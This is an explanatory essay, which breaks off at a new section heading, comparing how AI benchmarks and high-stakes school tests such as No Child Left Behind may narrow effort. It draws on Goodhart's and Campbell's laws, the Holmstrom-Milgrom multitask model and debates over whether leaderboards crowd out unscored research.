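# Do benchmarks narrow AI research? Evidence from machine learning and from high-stakes school testing

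## How school tests and AI leaderboards came to carry high stakes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI laboratories judge much of their work by benchmark scores, and many governments judge schools by their pupils' scores on standardised tests. Critics say that teachers who must raise test scores spend less time on whatever the test leaves out, and that researchers who must raise benchmark scores likewise neglect problems that have no benchmark. This shift of effort towards what earns a score is usually called narrowing.

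Education researchers can often compare schools or states that came under testing pressure with others that did not, which gives them some evidence of cause and effect. But studies of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, consist mostly of trends and histories. The two cases are still natural to compare, partly because the officials who brought benchmarks into AI had much the same motive as the politicians who brought testing into schools. Both were paying for something and wanted to know whether it worked.

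### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. The most familiar example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of the collection from 2010 to 2017. Researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean the data from the 2012 contest, which brought neural networks back into favour.

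The problem in the ImageNet contest was to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Contestants received about 1.3 million labelled photographs to train their systems. The organisers withheld the labels for a further batch, which served as a held-out test set. Systems have not learned from the examples in such a set, so memorising the training pictures does not help. The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. ImageNet used an error rate, and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the system's five best guesses. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score, and the best score so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art.

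The arithmetic is simple. For a model f and n test examples, where x is a photograph and y its correct label,

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a system that mislabels 5,000 of 100,000 photographs has an error of 5%. But researchers want to know how often the system would fail on new photographs of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the measured error stand in for this unknown error. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

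Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies in a model's training data, breaks the independence condition. It is hard to rule out for language models because they learn from enormous quantities of web text. Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best systems' scores bunch so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reports that error on the 1999 leaderboard for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, ranged from 12% for the simplest method to 0.7% for the best. Current methods have an error of about 0.13%.

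The choice of tasks is still not neutral. Of ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories, 118 are dog breeds and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The chapter attributes the number of dog breeds to an interest at the time in distinguishing many similar classes, but says the reasons for the exact selection are not entirely clear.

### Why funders wanted scores

American speech researchers got their benchmarks because funders had stopped trusting them. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, traces the distrust to John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. Three years later he published a much ruder letter about speech recognition. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like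 "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the money spent.

Funding for other areas of AI lasted longer and came with little scrutiny. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave a handful of university laboratories grants of two to three million dollars a year. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), drawing on a history that DARPA commissioned, reports that the agency's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged progress by how nervous the speaker looked and by the faces of the other grant holders. In the 1980s, companies sold "expert systems", programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, for jobs that the programs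 could not do, such as medical diagnosis. Investment then collapsed in what is known as an AI winter.

Accounts differ on who came up with the remedy. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who in 1985 proposed a competition on a dataset that contestants had not seen. Liberman gives the main role to Charles Wayne, who started DARPA's new speech programme in 1986, and says that Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM already worked this way in-house. The idea was older, but DARPA had the money to make everyone adopt it. Bill Highleyman, who wrote a doctoral thesis on handwritten characters in 1959, sent his data to other researchers, and the field of information retrieval, which studies search, had used shared tasks since the 1960s.

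In outline, DARPA chose a task and released a common body of training data, and teams from universities and companies built systems for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards laboratory that did not enter a system of its own, scored them automatically on new material. The teams then had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) presents this rule as a direct reply to Pierce. According to Koch and Peterson, the winning team received the grant.

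The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from the company BBN Technologies. The statistical system won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams entered the following year, and the statistical system won easily. The metric was the share of words that a system transcribed correctly, regardless of whether they mattered to the sentence. Koch and Peterson concede that the metric was crude but point out that it settled an argument that years of debate had not.

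Many researchers disliked the constant evaluations, and Liberman recalls complaints that they felt like going back to kindergarten. He says researchers came to accept them because shared tasks let newcomers join cheaply and because rising scores helped justify steady funding for decades, even when there was no product to show. Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher, remembered that people who had objected to testing twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

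### From grant condition to selling point

The habit lasted longer than the grant rules that had created it. Conferences began to run their own contests, and companies paid for some of them. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict customers' ratings, and over nearly three years 5,169 teams sent in 44,014 entries. Netflix scored them against about three million hidden ratings. It used half of these for a running leaderboard and the other half, on which contestants got no feedback, to decide the winner. Kaggle, founded in 2010, turned this format into a business and ran hundreds of competitions.

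Scores also became important for getting papers published. In computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, evaluation sections were unusual in the early 1990s but standard a decade later, according to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). Koch and Peterson say that state-of-the-art results became necessary, though never sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues. "Necessary" is probably too strong, since their evidence is largely interviews and documents, and there have always been theoretical papers that report no record score, but there is little doubt that scores came to matter more.

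Companies now use scores to sell. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-4 model in March 2023, the announcement gave prominence to a simulated bar exam on which the model had scored around the top tenth of test takers. Investors hear about scores too. On an earnings call in April 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model had entered Chatbot Arena in first place. (Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard without a fixed set of tasks: it ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.)

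### Testing and accountability in schools

A high-stakes test brings rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools based on its results. An accountability system is a set of rules that attaches consequences to schools' measured results. The best-known American example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001 and President George W. Bush signed in January 2002.

The act required every state that took federal school aid to test pupils in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. From the 2007–08 school year, states also had to test science, but only once in each of three grade bands, and science results did not count towards the targets in reading and mathematics. The act required no tests in history, art or music.

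Each state wrote its own tests and chose its own pass mark, which the act called "proficient". Each state also set yearly targets for the percentage of pupils reaching that mark, which had to rise to 100% by 2013–14. A school made "adequate yearly progress" only if it met the target overall and for each sizeable group of pupils, including the main racial and ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. At least 95% of each group had to sit the test. With limited exceptions, a school failed if one group fell short in one subject.

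Schools that received Title I money, the federal aid for schools with many poor pupils, faced penalties that grew with each additional year of failure.

| Consecutive years below target | What followed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Pupils could transfer to another public school in the district |
| 3 | The district also had to pay for outside tutoring for poor pupils |
| 4 | "Corrective action", such as a new curriculum or the replacement of some staff |
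| 5 | The district had to draw up a plan to restructure the school |
| 6 | Restructuring: for example, conversion to a charter school or replacement of most staff |

Congress also required states to take part every two years in the reading and mathematics tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which samples pupils across the country. Researchers use it as an audit test, meaning a second test of the same ability with no stakes attached, to check whether gains on the first are real. If scores on the state test rise by more than pupils' ability does, the difference is score inflation. To compare gains on tests with different scales, researchers express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations is small and one of 0.5 is large.

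The 100% target was unrealistic. As the deadline approached, more and more schools missed their yearly targets, and from 2012 the Obama administration let most states out of the requirement. In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the same testing schedule for each grade but dropped the 100% target and the escalating federal penalties. States now design their own accountability systems. These must include at least one measure of school quality beyond the usual academic ones, and many states chose absenteeism, but the academic measures must carry much greater weight. At least once every three years, each state must identify the lowest-performing 5% of its Title I schools, along with high schools that fail to graduate a third or more of their pupils, and see that they improve.

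In England, the Education Reform Act of 1988 created a national curriculum and national tests based on it. The government began to publish secondary schools' examination results in 1992 and primary schools' results a few years later, and newspapers turned them into league tables. Much of the pressure on schools is indirect, because parents read the tables when they choose a school, and a school's funding depends on how many pupils it enrols. School inspectors also look at the results.

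### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

People who worry about any of these systems tend to cite one of two "laws" from the 1970s, often treating the two as the same.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued in a mid-1970s paper that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on the pupils' gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought tests were useful indicators under ordinary teaching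 aimed at general competence, but believed they lost that value once the score became the goal.

In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. That year Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a humorous throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

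Goodhart predicted that a number will stop tracking what it used to track. Campbell made the same claim and added that the activity being measured also suffers. Either problem can occur without the other. If a teacher secretly corrects pupils' answer sheets, the scores become worthless while lessons go on as before. If a school doubles its mathematics hours and cancels history, its pupils may get better at mathematics and the test may still measure that accurately, but they no longer learn history. Score inflation is the problem Goodhart described. Narrowing falls under Campbell's second claim, and even a perfect test would not prevent it.

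### Three kinds of narrowing

Most people think of narrowing as a shift between subjects, with schools moving hours from history or music to reading and mathematics. The counterpart in research is a shift between topics, when researchers leave a problem that has no benchmark for one that does.

Narrowing within a subject is harder to see, because the timetable does not change. A mathematics teacher might drill the question formats common on the state test and skip parts of the curriculum it rarely covers. Similarly, a team working on ImageNet can raise its score far more by telling terriers apart than by recognising people, although both count as image classification.

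Schools can also shift effort from some pupils to others. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's pass rate rose when a pupil crossed the pass mark, but not when a strong pupil became excellent or a very weak one improved without passing. This gave schools a reason to concentrate on children just below the pass mark. Campbell had noted a similar effect in an employment office, where staff rated by the number of people they placed in jobs concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. Leaderboards can likewise shift AI laboratories' effort between methods, because they reward whichever method scores best today over one that might do better after years of work.

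## The view that scored targets crowd out unscored work

Critics of tests and benchmarks argue that all of these shifts happen because people have limited time and spend more of it on whatever is rewarded. This can happen even if nobody cheats or thinks the unscored work is unimportant. Economists, education researchers and a growing number of AI researchers hold some version of this view, and economists have stated it most precisely.

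### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage, when the theory of the day implied that employers should pay for results wherever they could measure them. They pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks and that employers can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the rest.

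Their opening example was a then-current dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill basic skills, and said a fixed salary would be better.

A small special case of the model shows when the opponents would be right. A teacher divides effort between a scored task, such as arithmetic, and an unscored one, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Call the two amounts of effort a₁ and a₂. Each unit of scored effort brings a reward v. Each unit of unscored effort brings a private satisfaction m, because most teachers care about more than the test. Effort also has a cost to the teacher:

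cost = ½(a₁² + a₂² + 2c·a₁·a₂)

The squares mean that each extra hour is harder than the one before. The number c lies between −1 and 1. When it is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, as when both must fit into the same school day, and when it is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

The teacher adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. That happens when v = a₁ + c·a₂ and m = a₂ + c·a₁, and solving the two equations gives

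a₁ = (v − cm)/(1 − c²) and a₂ = (m − cv)/(1 − c²)

The table sets m at 1 and raises the reward for the scored task from 1 to 1.5.

| How the tasks interact | Reward v | Scored effort a₁ | Unscored effort a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (c = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| They are independent (c = 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (c = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
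| | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, the larger reward halves the unscored effort. The teacher still works harder overall, so a visitor to the school would see more effort and better scores. At a reward of 2, the teacher puts no effort into the unscored task. When the tasks help each other, the same rise in the reward increases unscored effort from 2.0 to 2.33, because teaching more arithmetic makes reasoning easier to teach.

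Whether scored targets crowd out unscored work therefore depends on the sign of c, which the theory does not fix. The limited hours in a school day push c up, but a child who can do arithmetic easily is easier to teach to reason, which pushes it down. An AI laboratory faces the same ambiguity, since its engineers' time is limited but a technique that raises a benchmark score may also help with problems that have no benchmark. Only observation can settle which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between pairs of tasks.

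Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. Suppose an extra unit of scored effort is worth B₁ to the employer and an extra unit of unscored effort is worth B₂. In the special case above, their formula becomes

best reward = (B₁ − c·B₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

Here r is how much the employee dislikes risk and σ² is how much luck affects the score. The top line matters most. If c is 0.5 and the unscored work is worth twice as much as the scored work, the best reward is zero, even if the score is perfectly accurate. The employer cannot measure the unscored work, so cannot pay for it directly and can protect it only by paying less for the scored work.

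Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care or helpful advice, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. If the builder can move attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed removes all the care, so a fixed fee is best. The proof assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus. In support of the theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that home-improvement contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while similar clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. That fits the theory but hardly proves it. They also mention another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and would void any deadline.

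### What a test leaves out

In education, the best-known version of the argument comes from the testing specialist Daniel Koretz. In *Using Student Assessments for Educational Accountability* (1996), he observed that many reformers already saw test-based accountability as the main tool for improving teaching. Defenders of this kind of accountability say that a good test is worth teaching to, because if officials align the test with the curriculum, a teacher who prepares pupils for the test is teaching them the curriculum.

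Koretz replied, in an interview with Education Week (2008), that even a well-aligned test is a small sample of a large subject. He compared it to a political poll. A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them, unless the candidates find out who the thousand are and campaign only to them. Teachers have little reason to concentrate on the sample when the stakes are low, but a strong reason when they are high.

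An invented example shows how scores can inflate even when a test is aligned with the curriculum. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 50 topics, and the state test always draws its questions from the same 20 of them. Pupils know 60% of the topics, spread evenly, so they know 12 of the tested topics and 18 of the others. Their teachers then move time towards the tested topics, until the pupils know 18 of those and 12 of the others. The score rises from 60% to 90%, but the pupils still know 30 of the 50 topics. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, concluded that alignment is desirable for other reasons but cannot by itself prevent score inflation.

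The argument depends on the test being predictable, and tests often are. Koretz told Tes, a British magazine for teachers, that new test papers are expensive and difficult to write, so it is easier to produce something similar each year. Another Education Week piece (2008) gives a first-hand account of administrators and teachers repeatedly working out which concepts always came up and adjusting their lessons to match. Their pupils then struggled on a slightly different test of the same subject. A benchmark with fixed tasks is at least as predictable, since researchers can often read the actual questions.

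According to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools*, Koretz argues that pressure over scores turns many kinds of good teaching into an act of self-sacrifice. This is the m in the two-task model. He does not think teachers stop caring about the rest of their subject. Those who care a great deal will go on teaching untested material, but they sacrifice more to do so as the stakes rise.

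David Berliner, an American educational psychologist, extends the argument to whole subjects. In *Rational responses to high stakes testing* (2011), he discusses several ways schools react to pressure, including cheating and pushing out weak pupils. He regards curriculum narrowing as the most rational, since it breaks no law and is likely to raise scores. He thinks it damages how tested subjects are taught, as well as taking time from subjects like history. Testing budgets are tight, so states tend to buy multiple-choice questions that machines can mark. Teachers then drill facts and procedures, such as "invert and multiply" for dividing fractions, without explaining why they work.

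Berliner also thinks that narrowing may eventually lower the scores it was meant to raise, because children who have had little history or science lack the background knowledge to follow harder texts. He reports that third-graders' reading scores differ mainly because of how fluently they decode words, while tenth-graders' scores differ mainly because of vocabulary and comprehension. A primary school that replaces science with reading drill may raise its third-graders' scores but lower the same children's scores in tenth grade. He expects poor children to lose most, because richer families supply more of the missing knowledge outside school.

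If he is right, science and reading support each other in a pupil's learning over a decade, but they still compete for the third-grade teacher's time and can crowd each other out within a school year. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward likewise depends on how the tasks interact in the employee's costs, whatever their combined value to the employer.

Berliner's evidence that testing restricts thinking is weaker. It comes from a comparison of first-year university students in China, where the entrance examination has very high stakes, and the United States, which has no such examination in science. The Chinese students averaged 85.9 on a test about forces and the Americans 49.3. On electricity and magnetism the averages were 65.6 and 26.6, but on scientific reasoning they were almost equal, at 74.7 and 74.2. Berliner infers that Chinese schools may have sacrificed reasoning.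 But the Chinese students did no worse than the Americans on reasoning, though they came from more selective universities, and the two countries differ in many ways besides their examinations. The figures fit a milder claim, that years of work on examinable physics did little to help or harm reasoning.

### Safe bets in research

Researchers have far more freedom than teachers to choose what they work on, but Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks have pushed most researchers in the same direction. They draw on documents, 45 interviews, and keyword searches of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

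Proponents of this view say that in most sciences, colleagues judge a piece of work slowly and by several standards, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and whether it explains something. Machine learning researchers used to do some of this alongside their benchmarks. Papers often included a "learning curve", a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced these plots. Researchers now get less credit for making a method easier to understand or cheaper to train.

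Koch and Peterson also argue that if a paper needs a record score, the safest choice is to start from the method that holds the record and improve it slightly. Suppose that such a tweak has a 60% chance of beating the record by 0.2 points, and that a new approach has a 5% chance of beating it by 5 points. The new approach yields about twice as much progress on average (0.25 points against 0.12), but the tweak yields twelve times as many record-setting papers. Both projects aim at the benchmark, so this problem would remain even if the benchmark covered everything that mattered. A principal scientist at Apple whom they interviewed described adding more data and computing power as the path of least resistance, because the improvement may shrink but "at least you are guaranteed" to get one.

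The invented figures leave out the rewards of a large success. The team whose neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin gained much more than one publication. So the gamble is less unfavorable than a count of papers suggests, though it may still be a bad one for a doctoral student who needs results within a few years.

The University of Chicago's profile of Bernard Koch's work, *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, reports his argument that evaluation shapes future research as well as judging finished work, because what a field chooses to publish and promote affects what its members do next. A revised version of the history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and deep learning (the use of large neural networks with many layers) excels at it. But such networks are hard to understand, so reviewers find it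 harder to judge them by anything except their benchmark scores. This increases the influence of benchmarks, which in turn favours more deep learning.

Some researchers did not see this as a loss. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech in 2017 to compare deep learning to alchemy, Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, did not dispute that theory lagged behind. He replied that it made no sense to keep using weaker methods just because they came with theory, and compared doing so to searching for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson accept much of his argument and credit benchmarks with the speed of recent progress, but they decline to say whether organising a field around them makes it better or worse at producing knowledge.

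Their history also does not show how much of the narrowing benchmarks caused. They blame cheap graphics chips, huge datasets and the interests of large companies as well, which all arrived at about the same time. By their counts, the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly flat after 2013 while the number on neural networks grew rapidly. Other methods therefore had a shrinking share of a growing field, which is weaker evidence of crowding out than a fall in the number of papers would be.

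Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar complaint from inside the field. He says that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so a simple idea tested in a small experiment struggles to get published, and groups without large budgets suffer most. He also blames theorists for demanding elaborate proofs about idealised systems. He describes three pieces of research of the kind he would like to see more of, including one that trains networks on blends of two examples. All three are well known, so simple ideas do sometimes get through, but these cases can't show how many did not.

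### Ideas that score badly at first

The most ambitious statement of this view is a second position paper, a conference paper that argues a case instead of reporting an experiment. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the biological term "exaptation", for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became useful for another. Small bones that once formed part of the jaw, for example, became part of the middle ear in mammals, which was possible only because they had survived long enough in their earlier role.

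Lotfi and colleagues think that ideas often prove useful for something other than their original purpose. Engineers developed graphics chips to draw images quickly, and the chips turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard method for training those networks, appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Nobody could have set a benchmark to find it, because nobody knew that it was needed. Researchers who drop whatever scores badly today may lose ideas that would have become essential later, a loss that Lotfi and colleagues call an "exaptation tax".

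Lotfi and colleagues argue that the tax falls on new work. An established method comes with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software. Someone with a different approach has to invent it, rebuild much of this support and still match the record score, usually with a smaller team. Their example is machine translation. Researchers published an early neural approach in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until neural ones became competitive in about 2014. Benchmarks eventually confirmed the merits of neural translation, but Lotfi and colleagues claim that benchmarks can delay such changes until a new method is good enough to win almost at once.

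Computers in the 1990s were too slow, and digital text too scarce, to train a good neural translator, so a low score may have accurately reflected what the method could do at the time. It is unclear whether more work in the meantime would have brought the breakthrough sooner. Another of their examples is evidence against crowding out. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to detect the fakes, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

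Lotfi and colleagues also worry about who stays in the field. Benchmarks favour groups with large computing budgets, which tend to be large themselves. They cite a study by Wu, Wang and Evans of 65 million papers and patents, which found that small teams more often disrupted an existing line of work and large teams more often developed it. But that study covered science and technology in general, so it supports the claim about team size and not the claim that benchmarks favour large groups.

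### Goals without an agreed measure

Lotfi and colleagues think the tax is about to become more serious because researchers increasingly want AI systems to be aligned and interpretable as well as capable. An aligned system acts in accordance with human values, and people can understand how an interpretable one reaches its answers. Neither alignment nor interpretability has an agreed test of success, whereas the question of whether a photograph contains a bird has a correct answer and Go has fixed rules. Philosophers and engineers use conflicting definitions of alignment, and researchers have not settled what an interpretable system must provide. Fairness has a related problem, since several reasonable mathematical definitions of it cannot all hold at once.

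Lotfi and colleagues conclude that people have to work out the standard through argument, and that a benchmark adopted too early will speed up work towards whichever definition caught on first. A laboratory might, for example, measure how often its model refuses harmful requests and raise that number without learning much about whether the model is safe. Critics could object that safety needs more measurement, and that some techniques for training models on human preferences succeeded because researchers could measure the results. Lotfi and colleagues answer that they want better measures too, but do not want a single score to decide which research survives before anyone has checked that the score tracks the goal.

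*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this worry. It reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks published over a decade, including evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability. If so, a laboratory can raise its safety scores by building a more capable model, and work aimed specifically at safety adds little to them. The review covers only papers that criticise benchmarks, so it cannot show how many benchmarks have these problems. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that European Union law now gives benchmarks a role in judging AI systems, which makes their flaws matter more.

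The contrast between the two kinds of goal is probably too sharp. Translation has no single correct answer either, yet researchers made progress on it for decades with crude scores. Parts of safety are also quite easy to check, such as whether a system deleted files that its user had told it to leave alone. The argument is strongest for questions where researchers disagree about what they are looking for, such as whether an explanation of a model gives people real understanding.

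### Visible successes and invisible losses

The obvious objection to this view is that benchmarks worked. The field that relied on them produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as well as modern image generators and chatbots. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the ethical case against benchmarks but still calls their success as a driver of progress undeniable.

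Lotfi and colleagues do not deny it either, but reply that benchmarks did more to exploit existing ideas than to produce new ones. Neural networks could win contests in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them while they were out of favour. Lotfi and colleagues add that success at making machines capable is no evidence of success at making them safe.

The first half of this reply is partly right, since a contest cannot choose a method that nobody has developed. But benchmarks have also helped produce new methods. Lotfi and colleagues trace AlphaFold's design back to attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh the relevant parts of its input, and credit the translation researchers who developed it. Machine translation was one of the fields most thoroughly organised around shared tests, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, a now-standard design built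 around attention, presented record translation scores as its main result. The second half goes too far. Decades of progress under one system of evaluation are at least some evidence of how well that system will work on a related problem, especially where researchers can check parts of the new goal.

A harder objection is that nobody can observe an idea that was never developed. All of Lotfi and colleagues' examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, so the record would look the same whether the tax were large, small or zero. They concede that they cannot name the lost ideas, but compare themselves to conservationists, who cannot say which extinct species would have proved essential and still have good reason to protect variety. They also say that the narrowing itself is visible in measurements showing that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing.

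The comparison with extinction is only partly convincing. An extinct species is gone, whereas the Finnish thesis remained available until it became useful. A field can lose the people who know how to make an unfashionable method work, along with their software and students. That loss is slower and easier to reverse than extinction, though rebuilding a research community can take many years. A fairer test would also count the unfashionable ideas that survived but never proved useful. Without that count, we can't estimate the average value of a protected idea.

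Critics might also say that special protection would shelter useless work. Lotfi and colleagues accept that some protected projects will fail and that nobody can predict which will succeed, so they propose support for a limited time, followed by a check on results. They argue that the field would waste some effort if they are wrong, but is discarding what it most needs if they are right. Moving effort away from benchmarks would also delay medical or scientific tools, however. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the case for weakening a reward depends on B₂, the value of the unscored work. Lotfi and colleagues assume that B₂ is high, though their own argument implies that nobody can measure it beforehand.

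## The view that shared tests focus effort and speed progress

Supporters of shared tests accept that people direct their effort towards whatever raises their scores. They think this is mostly good, because without a common target a lot of effort goes into work that nobody can check or build on.

### Three habits that speed research up

After ChatGPT set off talk of mysterious new powers in AI, the Stanford statistician David Donoho argued in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that AI's advances came from three practices any field could copy. Machine-learning researchers shared their data, shared their code in a form that let a stranger rerun the whole experiment, and competed on benchmarks in open contests. Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility", meaning that anyone can get all of this immediately and without asking permission, often with one line of code.

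Researchers used to share test data much more slowly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Ben Recht, recounts a case that began in 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Laboratories scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits. They tried a recognition method devised by Woody Bledsoe and reported that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman posted it to him on punch cards. Even after tuning, Bledsoe's method got about 60% of the characters wrong. Another researcher's method got 41.7% wrong on the same test, and a later team's got 31.7% wrong. That team also found that people misread 15.7% of the characters, so some of the errors were due to the data. The shared test settled an argument and helped researchers see what to fix, but probably fewer than 20 copies ever circulated.

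Today a researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one thing and post a better score, which prompts rivals to do the same. Donoho thinks progress is fast because many people can take part and they lose little time wondering whether a reported result is real.

| Missing habit | What researchers lack | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | A defined task and a number to improve | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |
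| Shared code | Rivals' methods to build on | The Netflix prize |
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

He worries most about competition without shared code, because the winning method may be a set of random tweaks that came out ahead by luck, and nobody outside the team can tell. This makes it harder to use his argument to defend today's leaderboards, since many leading AI companies publish scores but keep their code and training data private. Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, adds that even when a company releases a finished model, outsiders can learn only a limited amount from it without knowing what text it was trained on.

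Donoho cites several decades of contests that turned poor systems for recognizing faces, fingerprints and speech into roughly human-level ones, often with methods unrelated to neural networks. Biologists have held a contest to predict the shapes of proteins about every two years since 1994, and AlphaFold became known through it. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the resulting 2024 Nobel Prize the first for benchmark-driven research.

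Not all of Donoho's examples support the whole argument. He credits the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines partly to virologists who published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and to shared software for analysing it, but neither involved a contest or leaderboard. Another example, Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, spread so fast that a colleague soon told Donoho that nobody would take him seriously if he used anything else. After looking at the competing tools, he concluded that Seurat had won mainly because it was the easiest to reuse. Its spread was fast progress of a kind, but it also narrowed the range of tools in use for reasons that had little to do with merit.

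### Hills that researchers can climb

In *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, a discussion published alongside Donoho's article, Recht compared machine learning to a "massively parallel genetic algorithm", a program that makes many small variations on a solution, keeps the best and varies those again. In the passage that Lotfi and colleagues quote, he added that the field "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means making a small change and keeping it only if the score goes up.

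The method needs a score that responds to small improvements and takes little computation. Translation has had one for decades. A theory of why a network works has no such score, and a new drug gets one only after slow and expensive experiments. Kyunghyun Cho, who helped develop neural translation, thinks the field spends far too much time on problems whose answers are easy to check, which also tend to be the problems with the most data. His view appears in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a collection of researchers' opinions edited by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023).

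Recht says machine learning has thrived on open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing, and he wishes more people would study why the practice works so well. In his reply, he accepts Donoho's claim about speed and describes the drawbacks of that speed.

How much a field loses by focusing on shared tests depends on how many worthwhile goals lack a score that researchers can steadily improve, and organisers can sometimes create such a score. Drug companies want to know which patients a treatment helps most, but in a real trial nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can score a guess. Stephen Ruberg and his co-authors generated artificial trial data in which they had planted the answer. More than 100 competitors entered their contest, which had a first prize of $30,000. Other organisers score optimisation software on its speed and the accuracy of its solutions.

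Some goals are still hard to turn into shared tests. Donoho recalls that data-analysis challenges once had a much broader meaning, and entrants might try to understand a dataset or find an interesting way of looking at it. He describes the version that engineers adopted in the 1980s as radical in its clarity but also "in its narrowness of focus".

### Why benchmarks should have failed

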